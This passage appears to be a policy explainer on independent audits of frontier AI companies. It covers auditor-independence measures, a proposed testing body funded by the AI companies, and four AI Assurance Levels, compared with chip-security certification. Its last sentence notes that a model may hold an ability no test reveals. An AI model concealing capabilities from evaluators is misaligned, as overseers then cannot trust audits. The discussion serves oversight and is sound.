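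To limit this influence, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on those companies. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Common Criteria authorities already have a similar power over laboratories, so the new body's effect would depend largely on whether it used that power.

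Another proposal, from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, is for a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. It would test models that they volunteer up to 30 days before release. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. The time limit may matter as much as the funding, since 30 days is about a third of the time ENISA suggests for testing one new chip.

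Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit provides. Level 1 matches the best current practice and would be the starting point for all developers of advanced models. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and look at the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

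The AI Assurance Levels resemble the AVA_VAN scale, but they depend on how thoroughly auditors can check a company's claims rather than on the strength of the attacker a product should resist. The proposal would work well in a case like the payment terminals, where a secret report and an anonymous laboratory hid poor work. It would help much less in a case like EUCLEAK, where the laboratories had the source code and were apparently not deceived. An auditor at level 4 could confirm that a company had reported every test honestly, but the model might still have an ability that no test revealed.
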